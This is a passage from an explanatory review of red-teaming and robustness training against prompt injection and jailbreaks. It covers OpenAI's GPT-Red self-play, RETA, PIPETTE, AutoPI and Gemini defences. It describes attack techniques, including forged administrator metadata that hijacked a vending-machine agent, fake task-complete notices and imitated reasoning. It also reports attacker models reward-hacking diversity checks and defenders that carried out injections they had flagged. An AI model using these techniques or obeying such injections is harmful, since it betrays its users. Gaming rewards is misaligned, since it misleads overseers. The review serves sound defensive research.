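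The private reasoning may have caused much of the drop in conversation quality, because a self-play run without it kept a chat win rate of 37.7% even with no ordinary examples. But without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% under the full method. Llama's chat win rate also fell from 24.7% to 21.4% under the full method, so including ordinary examples doesn't always prevent the loss.

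The training gave only partial protection against attacks it did not include. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell from 76% to 66%. Separate judge models scored these tests, so the gains do not come only from the defender learning to score well with WildGuard.

Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns, even when the seed request was about something else. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

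Generating attacks during training took 44–48% more time than using fixed ones. That increase is small compared with that of R2D2, which needed about 90 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary fine-tuning in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

Wallace and colleagues used the same idea on a far larger scale, mostly for prompt injection. They start from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models as agents, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. For example, the task might be to make slides from downloaded market reports. The training system picks a place where the defender will read outside material, in this case one of the reports, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside server.

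The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original report, then writes a malicious version of the report and revises it through practice runs against the defender, as Guo and colleagues' attacker does. The system inserts the final version, lets the defender continue the task, and updates both models based on the outcome, discarding the practice runs. OpenAI can convert many kinds of agent task this way, so the attack scenarios become more varied as its ordinary training tasks do.

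The attacker can change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, never the user's instructions to the agent. In some scenarios, the automatic checks also require the attack to match the format of the original material or stay within a length limit. When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts the user needs, since the defender might otherwise fail only because the task had become impossible.

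When GPT-Red tries an attack, it often sees both the defender's actions and the probability the defender gave to each token. These probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to working. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once, and in one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. In a test with a frozen attacker, revising one attack over many queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

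For indirect injections, the attacker's reward depends on achieving its goal, while the defender's depends on both stopping the attacker and finishing the user's task. Rewarding task completion should discourage the blanket refusal that made R2D2 look robust early in training. The rewards for direct injections are often simpler, with one side's gain being the other's loss.

GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, though less than on injections. A judge model scores how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the defender can lower this score by refusing or giving a safe partial answer. The system rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or similar change, because a successful answer would give the attacker no new information. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

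OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented safety training run. The training also included some ordinary tasks, which preserved abilities such as following instructions. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because it was trained to be good at attacking other models.

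### Trained and frozen attackers, one defender and many

Wallace and colleagues tested the design in smaller experiments, with a small GPT-5 model as the defender and instruction conflicts like those of Guo and colleagues. They trained the defender against each of three attackers: a frozen language model, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the self-play attacker.

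The test measured robustness to direct injections, and the choice of attacks may have favoured self-play. OpenAI has six benchmarks for these injections. Four contain attacks from its own trained attackers, and a fifth mixes attacks from trained and frozen attackers. Only the sixth, Tensor Trust, consists of attacks that people wrote in an online game. In self-play, the defender trains against a learning attacker, so it has practised on the kind of attack that makes up most of the test.

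The attacker also improved during self-play. Later versions were almost always better than earlier ones against both old and new versions of the defender, so the attacker was adding to its skills rather than just replacing them. An attacker trained against a fixed defender was good at breaking that defender but worse at breaking others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

In early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

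They illustrate the benefit with an attacker trained against nine frozen models. Attacks it found for one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of trained and frozen attackers, because they describe the collapse with a single defender only in words and don't measure how much variety the extra defenders added.

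Liu and colleagues also used a single learning defender, and their attacks stayed varied, so a collapse isn't inevitable. But their runs lasted only a few hours on small models, and longer training may give the attacker more opportunity to settle on one kind of attack. A collapse can also leave the defender with a weaker defence, because its training data covers a narrower range of attacks.

### How good GPT-Red is at attacking

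OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of a public competition from late 2025, in which people hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers, according to the announcement accompanying the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

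Much of this gap seems to come from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query GPT-5.1 and revise the attack. GPT-Red did better still, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten unfamiliar scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks on the harder ones.

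GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message whose false metadata made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: it lowered the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

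### What the attacks taught GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against other models, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 was not part of that self-play. OpenAI then had GPT-Red generate prompt injections and mixed them with a wide range of ordinary tasks in the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. The comparisons of self-play with other training therefore support the method used to train GPT-Red, but they don't measure how much its attacks helped GPT-5.6.

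Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6's training carried over to attacks it had not seen. They sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, then used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. This shows whether learning from easy attacks helps with harder ones, but both halves come from the same attacker. To test unfamiliar situations, they also kept one whole dataset from each area, such as web search, out of training, along with every task in agentic coding, where the model works with files and software tools.

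GPT-5.6's robustness was above 50% on all of these held-out sets and reached 89% on one. Nearly half of the attacks may still have worked on the hardest set. The sets are difficult by design, so ordinary attackers would probably succeed less often. Grading errors also keep any model from reaching 100% on some sets.

The largest published gain is against attacks that imitate the defender's private reasoning, which the model may act on as if it had already decided what to do. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 was trained to follow the instruction hierarchy but not against a strong automated attacker. The two models also differ in other ways, so GPT-Red's contribution could be smaller than the 91-point gap. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack, so the result measures resistance to a known type of attack more than to new ones.

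GPT-Red also made new, adaptive attacks against GPT-5.6 in the copy of the public competition, and fewer than 4% succeeded. This rate can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios with a working attack, not the share of attempts that succeeded. GPT-5.6 got a perfect score against the replayed human attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

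It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's progress on prompt injection came from automated attackers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known attacks hidden in the output of connected services such as email. Scores on this test rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2, and have been nearly perfect since GPT-5.4. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, but according to the announcement, it began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, most of the improvement on this test came before OpenAI used those predecessors. On a harder test with search results and function calls, scores rose more gradually, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

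The protection doesn't seem to have extended to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who tried to get harmful help over several turns, though OpenAI considers this evaluation provisional. The attacks GPT-Red contributed to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections, which fits the earlier finding that training on one kind of attack gives little protection against others.

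### What 0.05% means over many attempts

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one attempt in 2,000. An attacker who can keep trying has a much better chance. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 would be

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39.$$

Indirect injections are more of a concern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% in 18 independent attempts and about 98% in 100.

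Attempts are not independent, so the true risk can be lower or higher. Suppose the direct attacks worked 5% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The average would still be 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once. An attacker who knew which scenario was weak would need only about 14 attempts for an even chance of success.

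Real attackers face some obstacles that GPT-Red does not. Wallace and colleagues tested the models without the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, and someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether they worked. But an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of agents at once, so a success rate that is tolerable for one user could mean many successful attacks.

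### Whether GPT-5.6 lost ordinary abilities

OpenAI says in its announcement that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected" by the robustness training, based on tests of general ability and tasks it designed to detect needless refusals. Neither the announcement nor Wallace and colleagues' paper, including its appendices, gives scores for these tests or tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check how large a drop they could have detected, or whether some abilities fell while others rose.

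OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to questions from clinicians, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version of Sol released in ChatGPT in August made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model.

These results make a serious loss of ability in health or factual accuracy unlikely. But the models differ in much more than their robustness training, so a higher score for the new model can hide a loss from that training. If the rest of the training raised a score by ten points and GPT-Red's attacks lowered it by two, the new model would still score eight points higher. To measure the loss, OpenAI would have to publish results for the same model trained with and without the attacks.

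Smaller experiments give some reason to want that comparison. When Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts, its exam scores held up but its win rate in ordinary chat fell by five points. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, conversational ability improved slightly for Qwen2.5-14B but declined for Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's claim is still plausible, because GPT-5.6 trained on many ordinary tasks alongside the attacks, and the rewards for finishing the user's task discourage refusal. With its greater resources, OpenAI may also have found a better mixture of training tasks than the smaller experiments used.

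None of these figures concerns creative work. The system card for the August versions has sections on safety, health, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but none on fiction, humour or the variety of a model's ideas. The training tasks Wallace and colleagues describe are mostly search, email, coding and other work with tools. Rewarding the model for completing such tasks helps preserve its usefulness, but doesn't measure whether its stories have become more alike. OpenAI's statement may also be true of creative writing, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it is.

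### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI has continued to use GPT-Red's approach to train newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported near-perfect scores on both kinds of injection. The figures for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in October, come from 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The table shows the share of GPT-Red's attack attempts that succeeded.

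| Model | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Astra is far more robust to indirect injections than the other models, while GPT-6 Sol is only slightly better than its predecessor. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI may have changed the test between the two. Robustness has not improved evenly across OpenAI's models, and many people use the smaller ones. These scores don't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which are covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

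An outside test suggests that Astra has improved, but by less than GPT-Red's attacks indicate. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate fell by a factor of about 3 in this test, compared with 18 for GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

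If attempts were independent, Astra's failure rate of 0.21% would imply that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds only about 3% of the time. The two tests use different scenarios, so their results need not agree. But a model trained against GPT-Red and its relatives should do especially well against GPT-Red. Attacks from a source that OpenAI did not train against are probably a better guide to how the model will do against unfamiliar attackers.

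Astra also improved on jailbreaks, where GPT-5.6 had made little progress. OpenAI tested it with attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those in its training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI attributes this to improved robustness training. It also reports that Astra, though more robust, refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer unnecessary warnings than GPT-5.6.

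鲍 reports from OpenAI's system card that the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models sometimes mistook an obstacle for a prompt injection in tests of whether they respect restrictions. OpenAI raises this as a problem for interpreting the tests, and it is unclear whether robustness training causes it. But a model that learns to distrust the output of its tools could also come to ignore a genuine warning or access restriction. A test that checks only whether the model resisted attacks and finished its tasks could miss this mistake, because ignoring the warning might help the model finish.

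## When more attack data gives a weaker defence: RETA and PIPETTE

In OpenAI's early self-play runs, attackers facing a single defender often settled on one trick. Such an attacker can still produce thousands of working attacks, so a large collection of successful attacks may contain little variety.

Strategy coverage is the number of different kinds of attack in a collection. A set of 5,000 injections that all use the trick of pretending the user's task is finished has a coverage of one, while 500 injections spread over 20 techniques have a coverage of 20. Rainbow Teaming ensured variety by fixing the kinds of attack in advance in a grid. Two projects from 2026, RETA in June and PIPETTE in November, instead reward an attacker for finding techniques it has not used before, then train a defender on the results. Both report that large collections of successful attacks can make poor training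 data, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

The two projects drew on two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both are small language models that learn to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning. For each task, the attacker writes a group of injections. An injection earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the defender carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

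$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes injections with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one injection in a group of 16 succeeds, its $A_i$ is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that task.

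Against a strong defence, most groups fail completely. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe how the attacker then tends to learn from the few injections that happened to work, including details of their wording that had nothing to do with their success. As its injections become more alike, it becomes less likely to find a different attack, and eventually it stops exploring. When they used the standard algorithm against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attacker's average reward stayed near zero.

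PISmith adds a bonus to the algorithm for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's choice of words is. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because otherwise the attacker could earn it by writing gibberish. PISmith also gives rare successes extra weight, up to about five times the normal amount. To deal with rare successes, RL-Hammer instead trains against a defended and an undefended model at the same time, so that some attacks work from the start.

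Entropy measures variety in wording, so an attacker can keep it high by phrasing one trick in many ways. Explicit rewards for diversity have a similar weakness. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attackers tend to "reward-hack" these rewards, scoring well without producing the intended variety. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, RL-Hammer satisfied its own diversity check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

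Comparing embeddings of whole texts is less sensitive to exact wording, but it still measures how similar two texts are rather than how they work. He and colleagues point out that two injections with similar embeddings can redirect the agent in different ways, and two with very different embeddings can use the same strategy.

### Counting techniques

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) takes another approach. It labels each successful attack by its technique and measures coverage, the share of techniques with at least one successful attack. The labels come from a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis had published earlier, which divides injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes describe how an injection is built, for instance by disguising its source, obscuring the text, applying social pressure or setting up a fictional scene. Claude Opus 5.5 labels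 each text three times without being told which attacker wrote it, and a technique normally counts if at least two labels agree. Changing an attack's capitalisation doesn't change its technique, so it doesn't raise coverage.

Their own attacker, AutoPI, uses a language model to write an injection for every sub-technique, then reworks the failures. It can also skip this sweep and refine one strong attack. They tested AutoPI and other adaptive attackers against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents. The other attackers included Climbing the Hill, which trains by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. For the success rates below, all attackers had the same compute limit, but the coverage figures come from runs that were longer for some attackers.

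| Attacker | Scenarios with a working attack | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

A developer who chose an attacker by its success rate would pick Climbing the Hill. But more than 99% of its successful attacks include a claim of authority, so if a model were trained on them, its training data would contain few attacks without one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another system, ASPIRE. A search that only refined promising attacks succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

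AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it searches the same taxonomy that the researchers use to score it. When they compared 98 successful attacks from each attacker, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, so AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was much smaller than in the table. They also measured variety with embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's with one embedding model and more varied with another. AutoPI led with both models only on the scenarios that AgentDojo's standard attack could not break.

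These results show that more successful attacks don't always have higher coverage. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on any of the attacks, so the results don't show whether higher coverage gives a better defence.

### Training on two overused templates

He et al., who developed RETA, did train defenders. They first tested seven existing defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on AgentDojo. On average, the best static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

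Some of this gap comes from running the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases chosen as vulnerable. The highest attack success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so about half of the 20-point gap would probably have appeared without any defence. But the choice of cases can't explain the results for PIGuard, a classifier that screens text before the agent reads it. The best static attack on PIGuard succeeded 5.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 50.0%, almost as often as against the undefended model.

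He and colleagues blame the gap partly on narrow training data. In a pilot experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safe responses to a mixture of static attacks and attacks generated by RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates. After training, the success rate of InjecAgent, an unseen family of attacks, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The 25.7% is the undefended model's rate, so the trained model did worse on this family. The increase is 21 of 420 cases, which is small enough to be due to chance. Across all five families of test attacks, training lowered the average success rate from 33.3% to 19.6%.

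The average for the other four families must have fallen from about 35% to 17%. RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered on the templates used in two of these families, so the model had probably seen very similar attacks. We would expect low coverage to give strong protection on familiar templates and none on InjecAgent. But the experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned in the same way on the static attacks alone, so we can't tell whether adding RL-Hammer's attacks weakened the defence.

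The loss of ordinary ability is clearer. Benign utility, the share of tasks the model completed with no attack, fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. The model also remained vulnerable to genetic search, an adaptive attack that repeatedly varies its most promising injections. This attack succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5% before training.

### A dictionary of strategies

RETA's first stage trains an attacker against a frozen, undefended copy of the model and stores every successful attack. The attacker earns one reward for succeeding and another for using an unfamiliar strategy. To judge what is unfamiliar, the system keeps a dictionary of strategies:

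1. A language model reads each injection and writes a short description of how it makes the attacker's goal look like part of the agent's job.
2. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers.
3. Every 50 training steps, an algorithm learns 32 dictionary entries from the descriptions collected so far.
4. For each new injection, the algorithm finds up to five entries that together best match its description. A judge model then scores how completely they explain the strategy, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (fully).

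The third step chooses the entries $V$ and the weights $A$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert X-VA\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert A\rVert_{1,1},$$

where each column of $X$ represents one description. The first term is small when weighted combinations of the entries reproduce the descriptions accurately. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each description uses only a few entries. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Near-identical strategies therefore share the same entries, while an attack that mixes strategies can draw on several.

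If the judge gives a score of $s$, the diversity reward is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{s-1}{4}.$$

An attack that the dictionary fully explains earns 0, and one that it barely explains earns 1. When a successful attack scores 1 or 2, its description goes into the archive that the algorithm uses to learn the next dictionary. The attacker then earns less for repeating the strategy.

One learned entry covers injections that contain a false notice that the current task is over, followed by new instructions. Another covers injections that present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list. Nobody had to define these categories beforehand. But the reward still depends on a language model's judgement, so an attacker could learn to describe an old trick in a way that looks new to the judge.

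To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without it and divided each run into five phases. They trained a fresh defender on each phase's attacks and tested it on ChatInject, an attack family excluded from training. They also measured how well a fixed dictionary of known strategies explained the attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attacker | Attacks explained by known strategies | ChatInject success after training |
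|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 0.797 → 0.860 | 20% → 25% |
| With diversity reward | 0.777 → 0.659 | 50% → 20% |

The reward made the attacks less familiar over time, whereas without it they became more familiar. It is less certain that the reward helped the defender. The 30-point improvement with the reward looks large mainly because the first defender in that run was so weak. By the last phase, the defenders from the two runs were only five points apart.

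### Checking each action against the user's task

RETA's second stage uses the stored attacks to train the defender to check its actions against the user's request, which the attacker can't change. Many other defences check whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can evade them by rewording the injection. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the injection contains no commands and reads like the agent's own account of work it has already done.

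Before each action, the defender writes out its reasoning. A judge checks that the reasoning points out any text that tries to redirect the defender, and that the planned action follows from the user's task alone. The defender earns separate rewards for not carrying out the attacker's goal, for completing the user's task, and for passing these checks. The last reward has the lowest weight, so that a good explanation can't make up for a bad action.

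The defender first learns this form of reasoning from rewritten examples. He and colleagues collected cases in which the model had completed both the user's task and the attacker's, then had the model rewrite each one to complete only the user's. The rewritten examples teach the model to keep working during an attack instead of refusing a task it can finish.

They trained on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested on AgentDojo's four original task groups. The table compares RETA with the undefended Qwen3-4B and with Meta SecAlign, which trains on a fixed set of injection templates. The attack figures are averages over five static and six adaptive attacks.

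| Measure | No defence | Meta SecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of static attacks | 33.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Success of adaptive attacks | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| User tasks completed under adaptive attack | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| Benign utility | 61.9% | 64.9% | 60.8% |

RETA and Meta SecAlign look almost equally good against static attacks, but RETA resists adaptive ones much better. The best adaptive attack, genetic search, succeeded in 3 of 40 cases. But RETA completed fewer user tasks under adaptive attack than any of the other seven defences, and slightly fewer than the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it completed more than Meta SecAlign (49.2% compared with 47.9%) but was only slightly more robust, with adaptive attacks succeeding 3.75% of the time compared with 5.00%.

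He and colleagues also looked at the remaining failures. In some, the model correctly identified the attacker's goal as untrusted in its reasoning, then carried it out anyway. They suggest that training doesn't remove this behaviour because the security reward depends only on the task's final outcome, so nothing directly penalises an action that contradicts the reasoning before it. In other failures, the model distrusted information it needed. For example, when a user asked it to act on details in a document, the trained model sometimes treated those details as unsafe and left the task unfinished, even when there was no attack.

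The extra reasoning also takes time. With RETA, Qwen3-4B took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per task as the undefended model, depending on task type.

### How much came from the data and how much from the reasoning

RETA changes both the training attacks and the way the defender reasons, so its overall results can't show which change mattered more. To help separate the two effects, He and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-4B, each with only part of the method.

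| Training | Success of static attacks | Success of genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on static and RL-Hammer attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on static attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on RETA's attacks | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.90% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

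The first two rows use the same attacks and show the effect of reasoning. With reasoning, both kinds of attack succeeded less often, and the model recovered five points of the benign utility it had lost. The third and fourth rows show the effect of replacing the static attacks with RETA's, which also reduced both attack success rates and raised benign utility by 11 points.

The second and fourth rows describe models with different training, yet under static attack both have a success rate of exactly 4.19% and both completed 51.2% of user tasks. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, in which case one of the two reported effects on static attacks is wrong.

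The genetic search results are a safer guide because they differ between the two models, although they come from only 40 cases. Changing the attacks reduced successful attacks from 20 to 7, which is unlikely to be chance. Adding reasoning to fine-tuning reduced them from 16 to 11, and moving to full RETA, which adds both reasoning and the complete set of rewards, reduced them from 7 to 3. These last two differences could easily be chance. The evidence is therefore strongest for better attack data, and reasoning probably helps too.

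Even so, the comparison doesn't show that variety made the data better, because RETA's attacks had all succeeded against this model, whereas the static ones were fixed templates. A fairer test of variety would compare full sets of attacks that the same attacker generated with and without the diversity reward. He and colleagues came closest to this in the ChatInject experiment, where the final gap was small.

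### The larger collection that gave the weaker defence

Zorz reports that PIPETTE used PISmith and RL-Hammer to attack Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. It then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each method's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks.

| Attacker | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Highest attack success rate after training |
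|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and collected 67% more attacks, but the model trained on those attacks was easier to hijack. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested.

The rates correspond to 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks, so chance could play a large part. One way to check is to divide the difference between the rates by its standard error, treating the two sets of results as separate samples:

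$$z=\frac{0.475-0.275}{\sqrt{0.375\times0.625\times\left(\frac1{40}+\frac1{40}\right)}}\approx1.85.$$

Here 0.375 is the combined rate, 30 out of 80. The result is just below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the two collections were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test would be better. It would use only the tasks on which exactly one model was hijacked. The published totals allow for 8 to 30 such tasks, which would put $z$ between about 2.8 and 1.5. The evidence could therefore be fairly strong or quite weak. Each rate is also the model's highest across three attacks, and the two rates may come from different attacks.

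The other setups add only a little support. If each were equally likely to favour either collection, there would still be a 31% chance that the larger one did worse in at least three out of four. Simple attacks had already worked against the undefended model on the 40 tasks, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to attackers reusing the same trick across many tasks. But by their own measure, both collections added little new coverage after the early part of training, so low coverage alone doesn't explain why one did so much worse than the other.

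Repetition within tasks doesn't seem to explain it either. PISmith's collection has about 19 successful attacks for each task it broke, and RL-Hammer's has about 23. PISmith's collection is also larger and comes from a wider range of tasks. The difference must come from the attacks themselves or from how the model learned from them.

The comparison is good evidence against ranking attackers by how many successes they collect, but it isn't evidence that adding attacks to a collection makes a defence worse, because the two collections came from different attackers and differ in more than size. To test the effect of size alone, the researchers could train a model on 4,282 randomly chosen PISmith attacks and compare it with the model trained on all 7,132.

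PIPETTE's own method closely resembles RETA's. It sorts successful attacks by technique, gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new technique, and trains the defender to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Adaptive attackers with around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks against the three models tested this way.

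The training did not seem to make the model less useful. With no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks after training, compared with 61.86% before. If PIPETTE used the same 97 tasks as RETA, the model completed 63 tasks after training and 60 before, a difference too small to show a real improvement. Still, this is a better result than the 12-point loss in He and colleagues' pilot experiment.

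PIPETTE and RETA both come from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, and they use much the same tests. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that rewarding new techniques works.

### Changing coverage while keeping the amount of data fixed

Neither project varied coverage while holding the number of training attacks constant. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) did this for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, which also introduced the dictionary method that RETA adapts. They treated each jailbreak as a combination of reusable skills and found that later jailbreaks often recombine skills from earlier ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of the training experiment, models trained on sets of the same size resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the set covered more skills.

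This is more direct evidence for coverage than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer, because the amount of data can't explain the difference. It also suggests why coverage might protect a model against future attacks. If a new jailbreak mostly combines familiar skills, a model that has practised resisting each of them has a better chance of resisting the combination. That training would help less against a skill that nobody had used before.

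The result may not carry over to prompt injection, where the model must continue the user's task instead of refusing. Damianakis and Psounis propose an experiment that could test this. They suggest training defenders on AutoPI's attacks and on those of other attackers with equal training budgets, then testing all the defenders against new adaptive attacks.

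## Robustness training in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic also train their models against prompt injection. Google DeepMind described its method in 2025, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-Red and its self-play training. Anthropic has reported that training Claude to recognise malicious instructions in one place made early versions more likely to obey them in another.

### Fine-tuning Gemini on attacks that worked

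*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, studies a Gemini assistant that uses tools such as email. The assistant can access private information about the user, and the attacker controls one piece of text that the assistant retrieves. An attack succeeds if the assistant calls a tool that sends this information to the attacker.

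Four automated attacks search for injections. In Actor Critic, a language model writes an injection and repeatedly revises it based on the probability that Gemini will make the harmful tool call. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the information and adds random tokens, keeping those that make the harmful call more likely. An adapted version of TAP also revises its injections repeatedly, but uses only Gemini's text output. Real attackers can rarely see the probabilities that Actor Critic and Beam Search rely on.

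To turn the automated attacks into fine-tuning data, Shi and colleagues generated realistic conversations in which Gemini uses tools, ran the attacks to plant injections in the retrieved text, and paired each conversation with a response that ignores the injection and does what the user asked.

Google DeepMind first tried defences that don't change the model's weights. One of these, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that such defences worked against simple attacks but much less well against adaptive ones, so the company turned to training.

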